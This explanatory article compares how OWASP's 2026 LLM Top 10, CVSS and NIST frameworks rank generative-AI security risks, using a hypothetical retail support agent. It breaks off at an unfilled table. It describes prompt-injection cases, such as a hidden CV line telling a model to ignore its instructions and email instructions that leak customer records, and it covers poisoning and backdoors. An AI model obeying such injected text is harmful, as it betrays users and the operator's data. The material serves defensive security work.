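# How security frameworks rank the risks of generative AI

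## What is being ranked, and by what kinds of framework

A generative AI system is an application built around a model that produces text, code, images or actions. It includes the application's data sources, tools and permissions. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies use these systems to answer customers, search internal files and write software, and increasingly to carry out tasks with little supervision. Security testers usually find more problems in a system than the organisation can fix at once.

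Several bodies publish frameworks that help organisations decide what to fix first. Their rankings differ, mostly because they rank different things. Some rank broad classes of risk across thousands of applications. Others rate individual flaws, rank the results a security programme should achieve, or estimate the losses a particular organisation should expect. The top entries of two frameworks may therefore not be comparable.

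### How a generative AI application fits together

An LLM on its own takes in text and returns text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and builds an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. The text it can take in at one time is its context window, which the surrounding application fills for each request. The window typically holds the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the user's latest message and anything else the application has fetched.

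Applications often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application searches a store of files for passages relevant to the question and pastes them into the window. The model can then answer from, for example, a company's current returns policy, even though that policy wasn't in its training data. Tools also work through the window, where the developer describes each tool's name, purpose and required inputs. If the model produces a request in the agreed format, ordinary software reads it, runs the tool and pastes the result back in for the model's next step. Only that software connects to the mail server or the payment system, so the permissions the developer gave it limit what a bad output can do.

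*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, shows these parts in a general diagram. A trained model sits inside an application framework, with links to internal and external knowledge and, through plugins, to other systems. The diagram also has a training side, which can receive data from daily operation for further training. A company that buys its model cannot ignore the training side, because it runs a model that someone else trained.

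An agent is a system in which the model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Steve Wilson founded the list of LLM risks at OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security. In a September announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), he described a move from models that generate content to agents that act autonomously. He concluded that security teams should assume the AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and put enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do.

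### One channel for instructions and data

A model receives everything in its context window as a single sequence of tokens. That sequence can include both the developer's instructions and a stranger's email, and the model has no built-in boundary between commands to follow and material to process. Developers can add labels to distinguish them, but those labels are also just text in the same sequence.

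In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter's system that uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may follow that instruction. This is an example of prompt injection, which is input that makes a model behave in ways the developer did not intend. A user can type the input, or someone can hide it in content the model reads. The hidden kind is called indirect prompt injection, and the attacker needs no access to the system.

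Engineers have fixed this kind of flaw before by separating commands from data. Callers could once whistle control tones into the telephone network. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, stopped this by moving control commands to a separate channel. Databases had SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Parameterised queries prevent it where developers use them, because the database engine receives the command and the data separately and cannot run the data as a command.

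David C, who works at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that LLMs will get an equivalent fix. Researchers train models to favour instructions over data, mark untrusted text, or try to detect attacks. He accepts that these methods make an attack harder, but they all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not make one. He presents his conclusion as likely rather than certain and bases it on how current models work, so a different design could prove him wrong. Until one does, a team cannot close this kind of finding with a patch and can only make the attack less likely or limit the damage.

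He therefore treats the LLM as a "confusable deputy", a privileged component that a less privileged party can manipulate into misusing its access. In the worst case, an attacker can do anything that direct access to the same tools would allow. He recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text, a rule that came out of an online exchange between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

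### The example assistant

A hypothetical support assistant at an online retailer reads customer email, retrieves internal documents, sends email and issues refunds. It is an agent because it chooses its own actions. A security review produces five findings, lettered in no particular order.

- Finding A: instructions hidden in an incoming email can make the assistant send out customer records. The attacker needs only the support address. The attack works because one model reads strangers' mail, can look up records and can send mail, which is the combination that David C advises against.
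- Finding B: the refund tool has no limit and no approval step. A manipulated assistant could pay out any sum, and so could one that had simply misread a complaint. OWASP's term is excessive agency: more functions, permissions or autonomy than a system needs, so that a bad model output causes real damage.
- Finding C: the assistant gives wrong policy answers, and staff act on them. Nobody has to attack anything for this to happen. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), name "confident yet incorrect answers" among the risks that come with AI.
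- Finding D: the assistant uses an unsigned third-party model adapter, a small file of extra trained values that adjusts a model for a particular job. Without a digital signature the retailer cannot confirm who made the file or whether anyone has altered it. Kiribuchi and colleagues count the distribution of malicious models among the routes to a full system compromise.
- Finding E: the assistant has no spending cap. If the retailer pays for each token, a flood of long emails can run up a bill without a ceiling, and so can an assistant stuck in a loop. Kiribuchi and colleagues file the deliberate version under "computational waste", a loss of availability.

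These findings are hard to compare because they are different kinds of problem. Finding A describes an attack path, while B and E describe missing safeguards. Finding C is a quality failure with security consequences. The adapter in finding D may be sound, but the retailer cannot tell. Some of the findings also combine. The hidden instructions in finding A could also request a refund, and the missing limit in finding B would then determine how much the attacker collects.

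### Vulnerability, risk, severity, priority, control

Writers on AI security use the words "risk", "attack" and "vulnerability" loosely. OWASP presents prompt injection as a security risk, David C calls it OWASP's number one attack, and Kiribuchi and colleagues describe it as a vulnerability when discussing OWASP's 2025 list. These usages are compatible, since an attack exploits a vulnerability and the possibility of that is a risk, but a ranking of attacks can differ from a ranking of risks.

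A vulnerability is a specific weakness in a specific system that someone can exploit or that can fail by itself, such as the missing limit on the retailer's refund tool. NIST's online glossary lists eighteen definitions of *vulnerability* from NIST publications and other government documents. The narrowest covers an error, flaw or mistake in computer software. Finding B barely qualifies under that definition, because the refund tool does what its programmer wrote. The broader definitions include weak procedures and internal controls, and several include weaknesses that an event can trigger by accident, so findings B, C and E can qualify. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, likewise says vulnerabilities can arise at any stage from design to deployment. The choice of definition determines which findings a scoring method can be used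 on.

Risk combines the chance of a harmful event with the size of the harm. NIST's entry for *risk* likewise combines adverse impact and likelihood of occurrence. For the refund tool, the risk might be a one in ten chance of losing 50,000 dollars to false claims this year. Both figures are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) distinguishes risk from threat, meaning a potential source of harm. A fraudster is a threat to every retailer, whether or not its refund tool has a limit.

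Severity is how bad a vulnerability is in itself, regardless of how likely or costly it is for a particular organisation. Suppose a jeweller and a seller of phone cases run the same assistant with the same unlimited refund tool. The flaw is equally severe in both shops because it lets an attacker do the same thing, although the jeweller could lose far more.

Priority is the order in which an organisation acts, and it depends on severity, likelihood, context and the cost of the fix. The jeweller may repair the tool today, while the other shop may leave it for a month, particularly if its payment provider already blocks large refunds.

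A control is a measure that lowers a risk, such as a rule that a member of staff must approve any refund above 50 dollars. That rule doesn't make the model harder to fool, but it reduces how much a fooled model can pay out. Most of the available remedies for prompt injection also limit the harm without making the model harder to fool. A team can therefore expect the vulnerability to remain after it adds controls, but to pose less risk.

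### Five kinds of framework

Ranked awareness lists order a small number of risk classes using evidence about many systems, such as expert votes and incident records. The best known in this field is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. Its current edition, OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), was published on 3 August for developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers. The ranking does not take the reader's own system into account, so the retailer can learn from it what to look for but not how risky its refund tool is. The entries also differ in kind. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the ten include prompt injection, which is an attack; excessive agency, which is a design fault; and misinformation, which needs no attacker.

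A severity score is at the opposite extreme of detail and rates a single vulnerability. The assessor answers set questions, such as how an attacker reaches the vulnerability and what the attacker gains, and a formula or lookup table turns the answers into a number. The standard system is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that serves computer security response teams, owns it, and software vendors and vulnerability databases use it too. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states in a heading that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk". The NVD, NIST's public vulnerability database, also distinguishes base scores, which reflect a flaw's innate characteristics, from environmental scores, which an organisation adjusts to its own circumstances. A team that ranks vulnerabilities by base score alone therefore leaves out likelihood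 and context, which also affect priority.

Some frameworks prioritise security outcomes instead of flaws. An outcome is a state of affairs that a security programme should bring about, such as having an up-to-date inventory of the organisation's software. The Cyber AI Profile, by Megas and colleagues, starts from the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and proposes which deserve priority where AI is involved. It is meant for any organisation that uses or develops AI, wants AI for its own defence, or faces attackers who have it, and it assumes that the organisation already runs a cybersecurity programme. It covers only cybersecurity, so finding C is near the edge of its scope. The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft, and NIST planned to follow it with an initial public draft in 2026.

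In a whole-system risk assessment, the organisation does the ranking itself. It considers the threats to one system, the system's vulnerabilities and, as NIST's *risk assessment* entry specifies, the controls already in place or planned. It then ranks the risks to its own operations and assets, and to individuals, other organisations and the nation. NIST wrote its guide to the procedure, Special Publication 800-30, for US federal agencies, and private organisations also follow it. This is the only one of the five approaches in which the assessor checks from the outset whether the payment provider already blocks large refunds. The assessment is labour-intensive, and its results apply only to one system at one time.

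Many useful references do not rank risks at all. MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, is a public catalogue of tactics and techniques for attacking AI systems, chiefly for security professionals. Its named entries, based on documented attacks, help a team notice what it has overlooked. Kiribuchi and colleagues also provide a catalogue, of eleven attack types. All eleven involve an attacker, so the catalogue does not cover an assistant that simply gets the returns policy wrong. The number of entries on a subject also does not show how important it is. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives model poisoning, the corruption of a model itself, three identifiers because NIST sorts attacks first by type of system and then by the attacker's objective.

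Catalogues of controls leave the same choice open. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 lists security controls for all kinds of information systems, and a retailer with five findings and a small budget still has to choose among them. Megas and colleagues report that NIST is preparing "control overlays" to narrow the choice. These are selections of controls tailored to particular uses of AI, including generative AI and single-agent or multi-agent systems.

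## How OWASP ranks risks by vote and incident record

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks ten classes of risk. Earlier editions based the order entirely on a vote among practitioners. For the 2026 edition, the project also collected 7,714 records of incidents in which AI systems went wrong and gave them a quarter of the weight. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone.

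### The entries and their history

OWASP published the first edition in 2023. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical at the time. The second edition is labelled 2025 but dated 18 November 2024. The ranks below come from a comparison of all three editions by Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents. A dash means that the 2023 list had no such entry.

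| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | 2023 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour, now including instructions hidden in images or audio |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 6 | Confidential data reaching an unauthorised channel, such as an answer, a log or a tool request |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | 8 | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the system needs |
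| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | 5 | Compromised or substituted models, adapters, data sets and platforms from outside suppliers |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | 3 | Tampering with training, fine-tuning or retrieval data, including backdoors that wait for a trigger |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | 4 | Uncontrolled use of the model, leading to outages, large bills or a copied model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | 9 | Wrong or unsupported output that is credible enough for a person or program to act on |
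| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | – | Extraction of instructions, tool descriptions and other material that users should not see |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | – | Flaws in the numerical index that finds text for the model, such as one customer's search returning another's documents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | 2 | Passing model output to a browser, database or other program without checking it |

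OWASP renamed several entries as it widened them. "Model denial of service", from the 2023 list, became "unbounded consumption" when OWASP added runaway costs. "Overreliance", a name that put the fault with the user who believed the model, became "misinformation". OWASP also merged the 2023 entry on model theft into unbounded consumption, and split the one on insecure plugin design between excessive agency, which covers what a tool may do, and supply chain, which covers where the tool came from.

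Excessive agency has risen and output handling has fallen in every edition. Unbounded consumption fell from fourth to tenth, then rose to sixth in 2026.

The reshuffle also affects anyone filing findings under OWASP's codes. LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 but means unbounded consumption in 2026, so Respan advises teams to record the edition with each code. Eric (2026) reported in a Taiwanese blog post, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, that on 12 August OWASP's landing page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the newest, although the 2026 document was already on another page of the site.

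### How the project built the 2026 ranking

The project leads, named by Cyber Security News as Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros, had to settle the categories before anyone could rank them, and they mostly declined to add new ones. They put attacks hidden in images under prompt injection, swapped model files under supply chain, insecure code written by AI assistants under improper output handling, and fine-tuning that removes a model's safety behaviour under data and model poisoning. According to Respan, they reasoned that thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain. These decisions can affect the ranking, since a broad category can receive more votes and cover more incidents than a narrow one.

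Hundreds of practitioners then voted on which risks matter most. Many must have known that both earlier editions had ranked prompt injection first, which may have influenced their votes. Agreement between the 2025 and 2026 votes is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent polls would be.

Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project drew its incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers, programs that read each record and assign it to a category, and found enough detail to sort 6,639 of the 7,714 records (86 per cent). The remaining 1,075 are enough to matter, because they outnumber the records in the average category. Prompt injection missed the top ten by incident count, so there must have been at least eleven categories. If each record went into only one, the average category held at most about 600.

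By the same reasoning, at least one category outside the published list had more incidents than prompt injection, because the list has only nine other entries. It may have been a candidate that the leads later merged into a broader entry.

The incident count also mixes weaknesses with actual harm, so "incident" is a loose term for some of the entries. An entry in a vulnerability database normally describes a weakness in a product, which a researcher may have found and reported to the vendor without anyone ever exploiting it. A database of AI harms collects cases in which someone was harmed.

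The leads gave the vote three quarters of the weight because, as they put it in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), "one noisy year of data" should not overturn practitioners' judgment. They thought the remaining quarter, given to the incident data, was enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the data differed sharply.

Reproducing the ranking also requires the rule that combined vote and data, the names of the databases, and the error rate of the classifiers. The release page and the September announcement from the OWASP GenAI Security Project include none of these, and neither do the reports by Help Net Security and ReversingLabs. The document itself may include them. It grew from 46 pages to 122, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the penetration-testing company Citadelo.

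OWASP took a more open approach with an earlier list of web application risks. *Top 10 2017 Methodology and Data* describes submissions from 23 contributors covering about 114,000 applications, and the raw data and analysis are on GitHub. That project could also calculate the share of tested applications in which a given flaw appeared at least once. The LLM records have no equivalent count of applications tested, so a category with 800 incidents may be common because the weakness is widespread or because many people use the kind of product that has it.

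### What moved between 2025 and 2026

Eight of the ten entries changed rank, but four of them moved only because other entries did. Apart from excessive agency, unbounded consumption, misinformation and improper output handling, the entries are in the same order as in 2025. Supply chain, for example, dropped one place only because excessive agency passed it.

Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, supported by both the vote and the incident data. According to Help Net Security, both indicated that damage is occurring where companies deploy agents. Jeremy London, an engineering director at Keeper Security, told ReversingLabs that early LLM applications were mostly chat interfaces or single-step tools, but that by 2026 agents with memory, tools and file permissions had become normal. This fits the rise. The incident data can justify a high position, but they can't confirm the rise alone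 because the project had no incident ranking for 2025.

Accounts differ on which entry the vote and the incident data agree on most closely, and the category counts would settle the question. In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the application security software vendor Invicti names sensitive information disclosure as the only entry on which the two fully agree, as does Citadelo. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project, named excessive agency in the September announcement.

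Unbounded consumption climbed the most, from tenth to sixth, and practitioners drove the rise. OWASP now describes the problem as cost asymmetry, in which an attacker spends almost nothing to trigger computation that is expensive for the victim. Agents make this worse. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, including repeated calls to the model, calls to outside services and retries of failed steps. Limiting the number of requests does little against that, and OWASP also recommends spending caps and automatic cut-offs.

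Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh for the opposite reason. Voters put it near the bottom, and the incident data pulled it up.

Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, as all five entries below it in 2025 moved above it. Its scope grew to include command-line terminals and programs that automatically fetch links in a model's answer. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped because everything above it had become more urgent, not because output handling had become safe. He is right that the fall does not show that the danger has shrunk, but it does not show that the other risks grew either, because a rank only gives an entry's position relative to the others. Web developers whose applications display model output have as much reason to check that output as they did in 2025.

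### What rule could give the published order

The simplest way to combine the two sources would be to average their ranks. An entry that came in position *v* in the vote and position *d* by incident count would get

score = 0.75 × *v* + 0.25 × *d*

and the lowest score would take first place. Prompt injection has *v* = 1 and a *d* of at least 11, so it scores at least 0.75 + 2.75 = 3.5. Now suppose that sensitive information disclosure, where vote and data reportedly agree, came second on both. It scores 2 and goes to the top of the list. OWASP published the reverse order, so either the rule or the supposition is wrong.

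Small changes to the rule do not help. If the project treated prompt injection as tenth by incidents, the score would still be 3.25. Changing the weights would work only if the incident data had a weight, *w*, of less than a tenth, because prompt injection in eleventh place scores 1 + 10*w*, which has to be below 2.

Dropping the supposition is possible but requires strained assumptions. If sensitive information disclosure came fourth in both the vote and the incident record, it would score 4 and fall behind prompt injection. It could then finish second overall only if the entry that came second in the vote ranked eleventh or lower by incidents and the entry that came third ranked eighth or lower.

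An average of scores works better than an average of ranks because it takes account of the margin of victory. As an invented example, suppose the project scored both sources from 0 to 1 and weighted the vote at 75% and the data at 25%. If prompt injection gets 1.0 from the vote and 0.1 from the data, its total is 0.775. Sensitive information disclosure, with 0.65 and 0.9, comes second with 0.7125. If its vote score were 0.8, it would total 0.825 and come first. With these weights, prompt injection stays first whenever its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the data. A large enough lead in the vote could therefore produce the published order without any special treatment.

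The leads' remark about moving an entry "a tier" suggests another method, in which the vote sets the order and a large disagreement with the incident data moves an entry by one tier. That would explain misinformation's rank. It would also move prompt injection down, since its gap is very large, unless the top tier was wide or the leads made an exception. Invicti gives some support to the idea of an exception, reporting that prompt injection kept first place mainly because OWASP believes strong defences keep it out of the records. ReversingLabs, however, reports that the balance of vote and data determined every final rank, which would rule out an exception.

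If the leads kept prompt injection in first place by exception, its rank depends on OWASP's explanation being true, whereas a rank produced by a weighted average of scores would stand without the explanation.

### Why the records contain so little prompt injection

OWASP attributes the low number of recorded prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". Teams work hard to block these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database, and the count understates the danger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's document as describing a risk that "mature teams already spend real money holding off". The explanation is plausible, because a team that limits what a fooled assistant can do may prevent a successful injection from causing harm, so no one reports it.

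This may not explain the whole gap. Companies also spend heavily on preventing data leaks, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks high by incident count. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Defences that are losing ground seem unlikely to be effective enough to keep the most feared attack out of the top ten.

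Vulnerability databases raise another difficulty because attention usually has the opposite effect on them. When many researchers look for a type of flaw, they find more examples and the number of entries rises. Intense work on prompt injection should therefore raise its count in a database of weaknesses, even though the defence effect should lower its count in a database of harms.

Reporting habits could keep the count of prompt injection flaws low even if nothing prevents the attacks. An entry in a vulnerability database requires a product, a version and usually a vendor who will issue a fix. If the retailer's assistant follows malicious instructions in a stranger's email, the retailer has no product to file the flaw under and no obvious reason to publish it. Vendors may also regard injection as a known property of language models and decline to list each new example as a flaw.

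The classifiers are a further possible cause. Both Eric and DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), an article on a French-language security site, describe a diagram in the OWASP document that arranges the ten entries in rings. The outer ring contains prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning, which are the entry points for an attack. The middle ring contains excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and improper output handling, which amplify the attack. The centre contains sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation, which are the final impacts. One attack can pass through all three rings, which in finding A correspond to the hidden instructions, the assistant's permissions and the leaked records.

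A classifier limited to one category would probably file that case as a leak, because that is what a news report or breach notice describes. Suppose 500 incidents began with prompt injection and classifiers filed four fifths of them by outcome. Only 100 would be counted as prompt injection, and the other 400 would be counted under entries such as sensitive information disclosure. The two entries reported to rank high by incidents but explain little about how an attacker got in are sensitive information disclosure and misinformation. Both are impacts, which is the pattern that sorting by outcome would produce. This is thin evidence, though, because nobody has reported where unbounded consumption ranked.

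Attackers may also have done this less often than practitioners feared. These explanations lead to different predictions, so suitable data could distinguish between them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | Many attempts, few successes, and more successes against weakly defended applications | Logs of blocked attempts, compared with outcomes at companies with and without defences |
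| Reporting habits | Many cases in private files that never reach public databases | Anonymised case counts from insurers and incident-response firms |
| Database scope | Very different shares of prompt injection in each database | Category counts published separately for each database |
| Classification by outcome | Many "disclosure" cases that began with an injected instruction | A random sample that people label again, with cause and impact recorded separately |
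| Few attacks | Few attempts even against undefended applications | Decoy assistants that record every attempt made on them |

The project could split the counts by database and relabel a sample using material it already has. The other tests need data that companies hold privately.

Even if OWASP's explanation is correct, first place could reflect the size of a risk either before or after defences are in place. The vote seems to measure risk before defences, since OWASP justifies the rank by pointing to the money that teams spend. If so, a company that has done nothing about prompt injection should take the rank at face value, but one that has already limited its assistant's permissions and tested those limits may have a larger remaining problem further down the list.

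### Why misinformation ranks higher by incidents than by votes

OWASP interprets the misinformation gap as a mistake by the voters. In its view, they were thinking of a person who believes a chatbot's wrong answer, while newer systems pass the answer straight to another program, which then takes a wrong action. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, which an engineer then spends three hours investigating.

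But the databases may also overrepresent misinformation. A wrong answer from a public chatbot is easy to spot without forensic work and makes a good news story, so a harm database that draws on public reports would collect many such cases even if the average one did little damage. The category also covers any incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that someone might act on, so a classifier could easily put a vague record there.

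The voters may also have been judging something other than how often each risk causes harm. Security practitioners often treat a wrong answer as a quality problem for another department when no attacker is involved. A voter who thinks about the worst plausible case could accept that misinformation is frequent and still rank it below a stolen customer database. Patel similarly told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data reflect what has caused harm.

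To choose between these readings, the project would need to know the loss from each incident as well as the number of incidents. It could also ask voters to rate likelihood and damage separately. If OWASP is right that agents have changed the problem, a growing share of incidents should involve software acting on wrong output. If most incidents still involve a person reading a bad answer on a screen, the voters' view of the problem was not out of date.

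OWASP's leads treated the two gaps unevenly, concluding that the data were misleading when they ranked prompt injection low but that the voters were wrong when the data ranked misinformation high. Both conclusions could be true, but the leads had to decide which source to believe in each case, because the weighting does not settle that. Miessler made this complaint about earlier OWASP lists in *owasp top 10 lists are art not science*, arguing that experts produce them with the help of patchy and biased data, that the results are usually good, and that OWASP should be open about the process. The 2026 edition is partly open about it, since it reports where the vote and data disagreed and how much each counted.

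### The self-repair objection to excessive agency

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the high ranking of excessive agency. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, and that restricting this freedom makes it less capable and less secure. He accepts OWASP's advice to limit the damage a manipulated model can do, but expects security teams to respond by adding approval steps. He said these work badly for agents because an agent behaves in new ways each time it runs, so nobody can approve its behaviour in advance. He favours detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt.

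Dave Hayes, a vice president at the access-control company FusionAuth, told the same outlet that permissions determine what a fooled model is allowed to do, and that ordinary software can enforce them the same way every time. He was not answering Maccherone, but his point works as a reply. He recommends credentials that give access only to the necessary records, expire quickly and can be revoked. Nobody has to predict an agent's behaviour to set these limits. The payment software can refuse any refund above 50 dollars, whatever reasoning led to the request.

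Much of the dispute is about which permissions a repair needs. OWASP objects to agency beyond what the system requires, so an agent that needs access to its own logs and configuration to fix faults doesn't automatically have excessive agency. The retailer could grant that access and still keep the refund limit in a separate system that the assistant cannot change. Maccherone's objection is stronger when the limit itself is faulty, because the agent would need permission to change the limit to repair it. But with that permission, it could also be talked into removing the limit. Fast feedback is useful alongside a limit but is a poor substitute for one here, because it may arrive after the money has gone.

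### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP announced a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It covers the risks of models that are actors, leaving those of models that are components to the other list. A component does a job inside an application, such as summarising a document for a program that decides what happens next. According to the project leads, a model becomes an actor when it can call tools, carries memory between sessions, and causes downstream effects.

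The September announcement and the coverage of the LLM list do not explain how OWASP ordered the agentic list. Wilson's remarks suggest that OWASP used judgment rather than incident data. He told ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first time in three years of work on the LLM list that the project had enough data to influence the ranking, and the agentic list came out eight months earlier.

The boundary between a component and an actor is hard to apply. The example assistant calls tools and causes consequences, but its description doesn't mention memory between sessions. It is still a component if all three features are necessary, but an actor if tools and consequences are enough. Respan reports that many real incidents fall on this boundary and that OWASP advises teams to read both lists.

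The LLM list also covers agents. Excessive agency is, almost by definition, a risk of systems that take actions, and it rose to third because companies had deployed agents. OWASP handles the overlap with cross-references, which Invicti finds in the entries for excessive agency and unbounded consumption. A team that used only the LLM list would see that agents are a major concern but would miss OWASP's separate list for agents.

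### Findings A to E on the 2026 list

The OWASP list ranks classes of risk, so a team can rank its own findings only by matching each one to an entry and using that entry's rank.

| Finding | Closest entry | 2026 rank | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hidden instructions in email | Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| B: refunds without limit or approval | Excessive agency | 3 | 6 |
| D: unsigned model adapter | Supply chain | 4 | 3 |
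| E: no spending cap | Unbounded consumption | 6 | 10 |
| C: wrong policy answers | Misinformation | 7 | 9 |

Finding A also fits sensitive information disclosure, which ranks second, and excessive agency, but it comes first in any case. Finding B matches two of the three causes that OWASP gives for excessive agency: the missing limit is an excessive permission, and the missing approval step is excessive autonomy. The third cause, excessive functionality, does not apply because the assistant needs a refund tool to do its job. Finding D fits the supply chain entry closely, since the 2026 text covers model files that do not match their supplier's description and lists signatures as one remedy. Data and model poisoning would also apply if the retailer discovered that someone had tampered with the adapter.

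Under the 2025 list the order would have been A, D, B, C, E. The new edition moves the refund tool ahead of the adapter and the spending cap ahead of the wrong answers, although nothing in the retailer's system has changed. Following the new order is reasonable if the retailer had no information of its own, because the newer list reflects more evidence about what goes wrong elsewhere, but the change would be a poor reason to interrupt a repair already under way.

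Eric points out that the ring diagram supports another way of using the list. Attacks move from the outer ring towards the centre, so a defender can start at the centre with the impact that would harm the organisation most, then work outwards to the weaknesses that lead to it. A retailer most worried about losing customer records would start with sensitive information disclosure and arrive at finding A. The diagram is less helpful if the main worry is false refunds, because the three central impacts are leaked data, exhausted resources and misinformation, and an unauthorised payment isn't clearly any of them. The retailer would have to add that impact to the diagram before working outwards to finding B.

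## Scoring a single flaw with CVSS and vendor severity classes

OWASP's list gives every prompt injection flaw the same rank, whether the affected assistant can only chat or can also send out customer records. With the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an assessor scores one flaw in one system, so those two cases can receive different scores. FIRST released the current version, 4.0, on 1 November 2023, according to Red Hat's *FIRST announces CVSS v4.0 release*. Many published scores still use version 3.1, including those for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

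### The metrics and the calculation

The base score uses eleven metrics, five for how hard the flaw is to exploit and six for the damage it can cause. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the metrics and their values.

| Metric | Values, most severe first | What the assessor decides |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network, adjacent, local, physical | How close the attacker must get |
| Attack complexity | Low, high | Whether the attacker must get round a defence |
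| Attack requirements | None, present | Whether success depends on conditions that the attacker does not control |
| Privileges required | None, low, high | What access the attacker needs beforehand |
| User interaction | None, passive, active | What another person must do for the attack to work |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system (three metrics) | High, low, none | How much the attacker can read, alter or disrupt in the system that has the flaw |
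| The same three for subsequent systems | High, low, none | How much harm spreads to other systems |

Version 3.1 assigns a number to each of the assessor's answers and puts the numbers into a formula. Version 4.0 sorts the answers into six groups and uses a lookup table. The scoring code that Debian distributes labels the groups exploitability, complexity, vulnerable system, subsequent system, exploitation and security requirements. Each group has two or three levels, with 0 as the worst, and the six levels together form one of 270 possible codes, called MacroVectors. FIRST derived the scores in the table by asking security experts to compare flaws with different codes, so a CVSS number rests on expert opinion, much as OWASP's vote does. Scores of 9.0 and above are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

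An organisation can refine the base score with threat and environmental metrics. The threat metric, exploit maturity, records whether anyone has attacked the flaw, whether a demonstration of the attack is public, or neither. The environmental metrics let the organisation replace any base value with one that fits its own installation, and rate how much it depends on confidentiality, integrity and availability. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies that the calculation assumes the highest severity for these metrics until someone fills them in. Six supplemental metrics, such as whether an attacker can automate the attack, add information but do not change the score.

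Rapid7 (2023) explains that CVSS-B is the base score alone, while CVSS-BTE also includes the threat and environmental scores. CVSS-BTE comes much closer to measuring risk, but many teams use only the base score. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 users of version 3.1 and found that only 55 per cent used any of the optional scores at work.

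### Finding A, step by step

In finding A, instructions hidden in an incoming email make the retailer's assistant send out customer records. The attacker works over the network and needs no account. Nobody at the retailer has to open the email, because the assistant reads it automatically. If no filter blocks the attack and it works reliably, all five exploitability metrics take their most severe value.

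The damage is a high loss of confidentiality. The attacker alters no records and the assistant keeps running, so integrity and availability are None. If the records count as part of the assistant's own system, the three metrics for subsequent systems are None as well. CVSS abbreviates these answers into a line of text called a vector, in which "AV:N", for example, means that the attack vector is Network, and "VC:H" means a high loss of confidentiality in the vulnerable system.

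The first two groups, exploitability and complexity, are at level 0. The vulnerable-system group is at level 1, because level 0 requires high damage to both confidentiality and integrity. The subsequent-system group is at level 2, the mildest level for that group. The last two groups are at level 0 by default. Together, these levels form the code 001200, and its entry in the table is 8.8.

The score of 8.8 belongs to the worst flaw with that code, so Finding A gets a small deduction. The worst flaw would also do low damage to integrity and high damage to availability, which makes Finding A three steps milder on this group's eight-step scale. The next code down in the group scores 8.0, so the gap is 0.8, and three eighths of it is 0.3. The method averages this 0.3 with zeros from the three other groups that have a lower level, which gives 0.075. Subtracting that from 8.8 and rounding gives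 8.7, which is rated High.

Changing one answer at a time shows how much depends on the assessor's assumptions.

| Change to finding A | Score |
|---|---|
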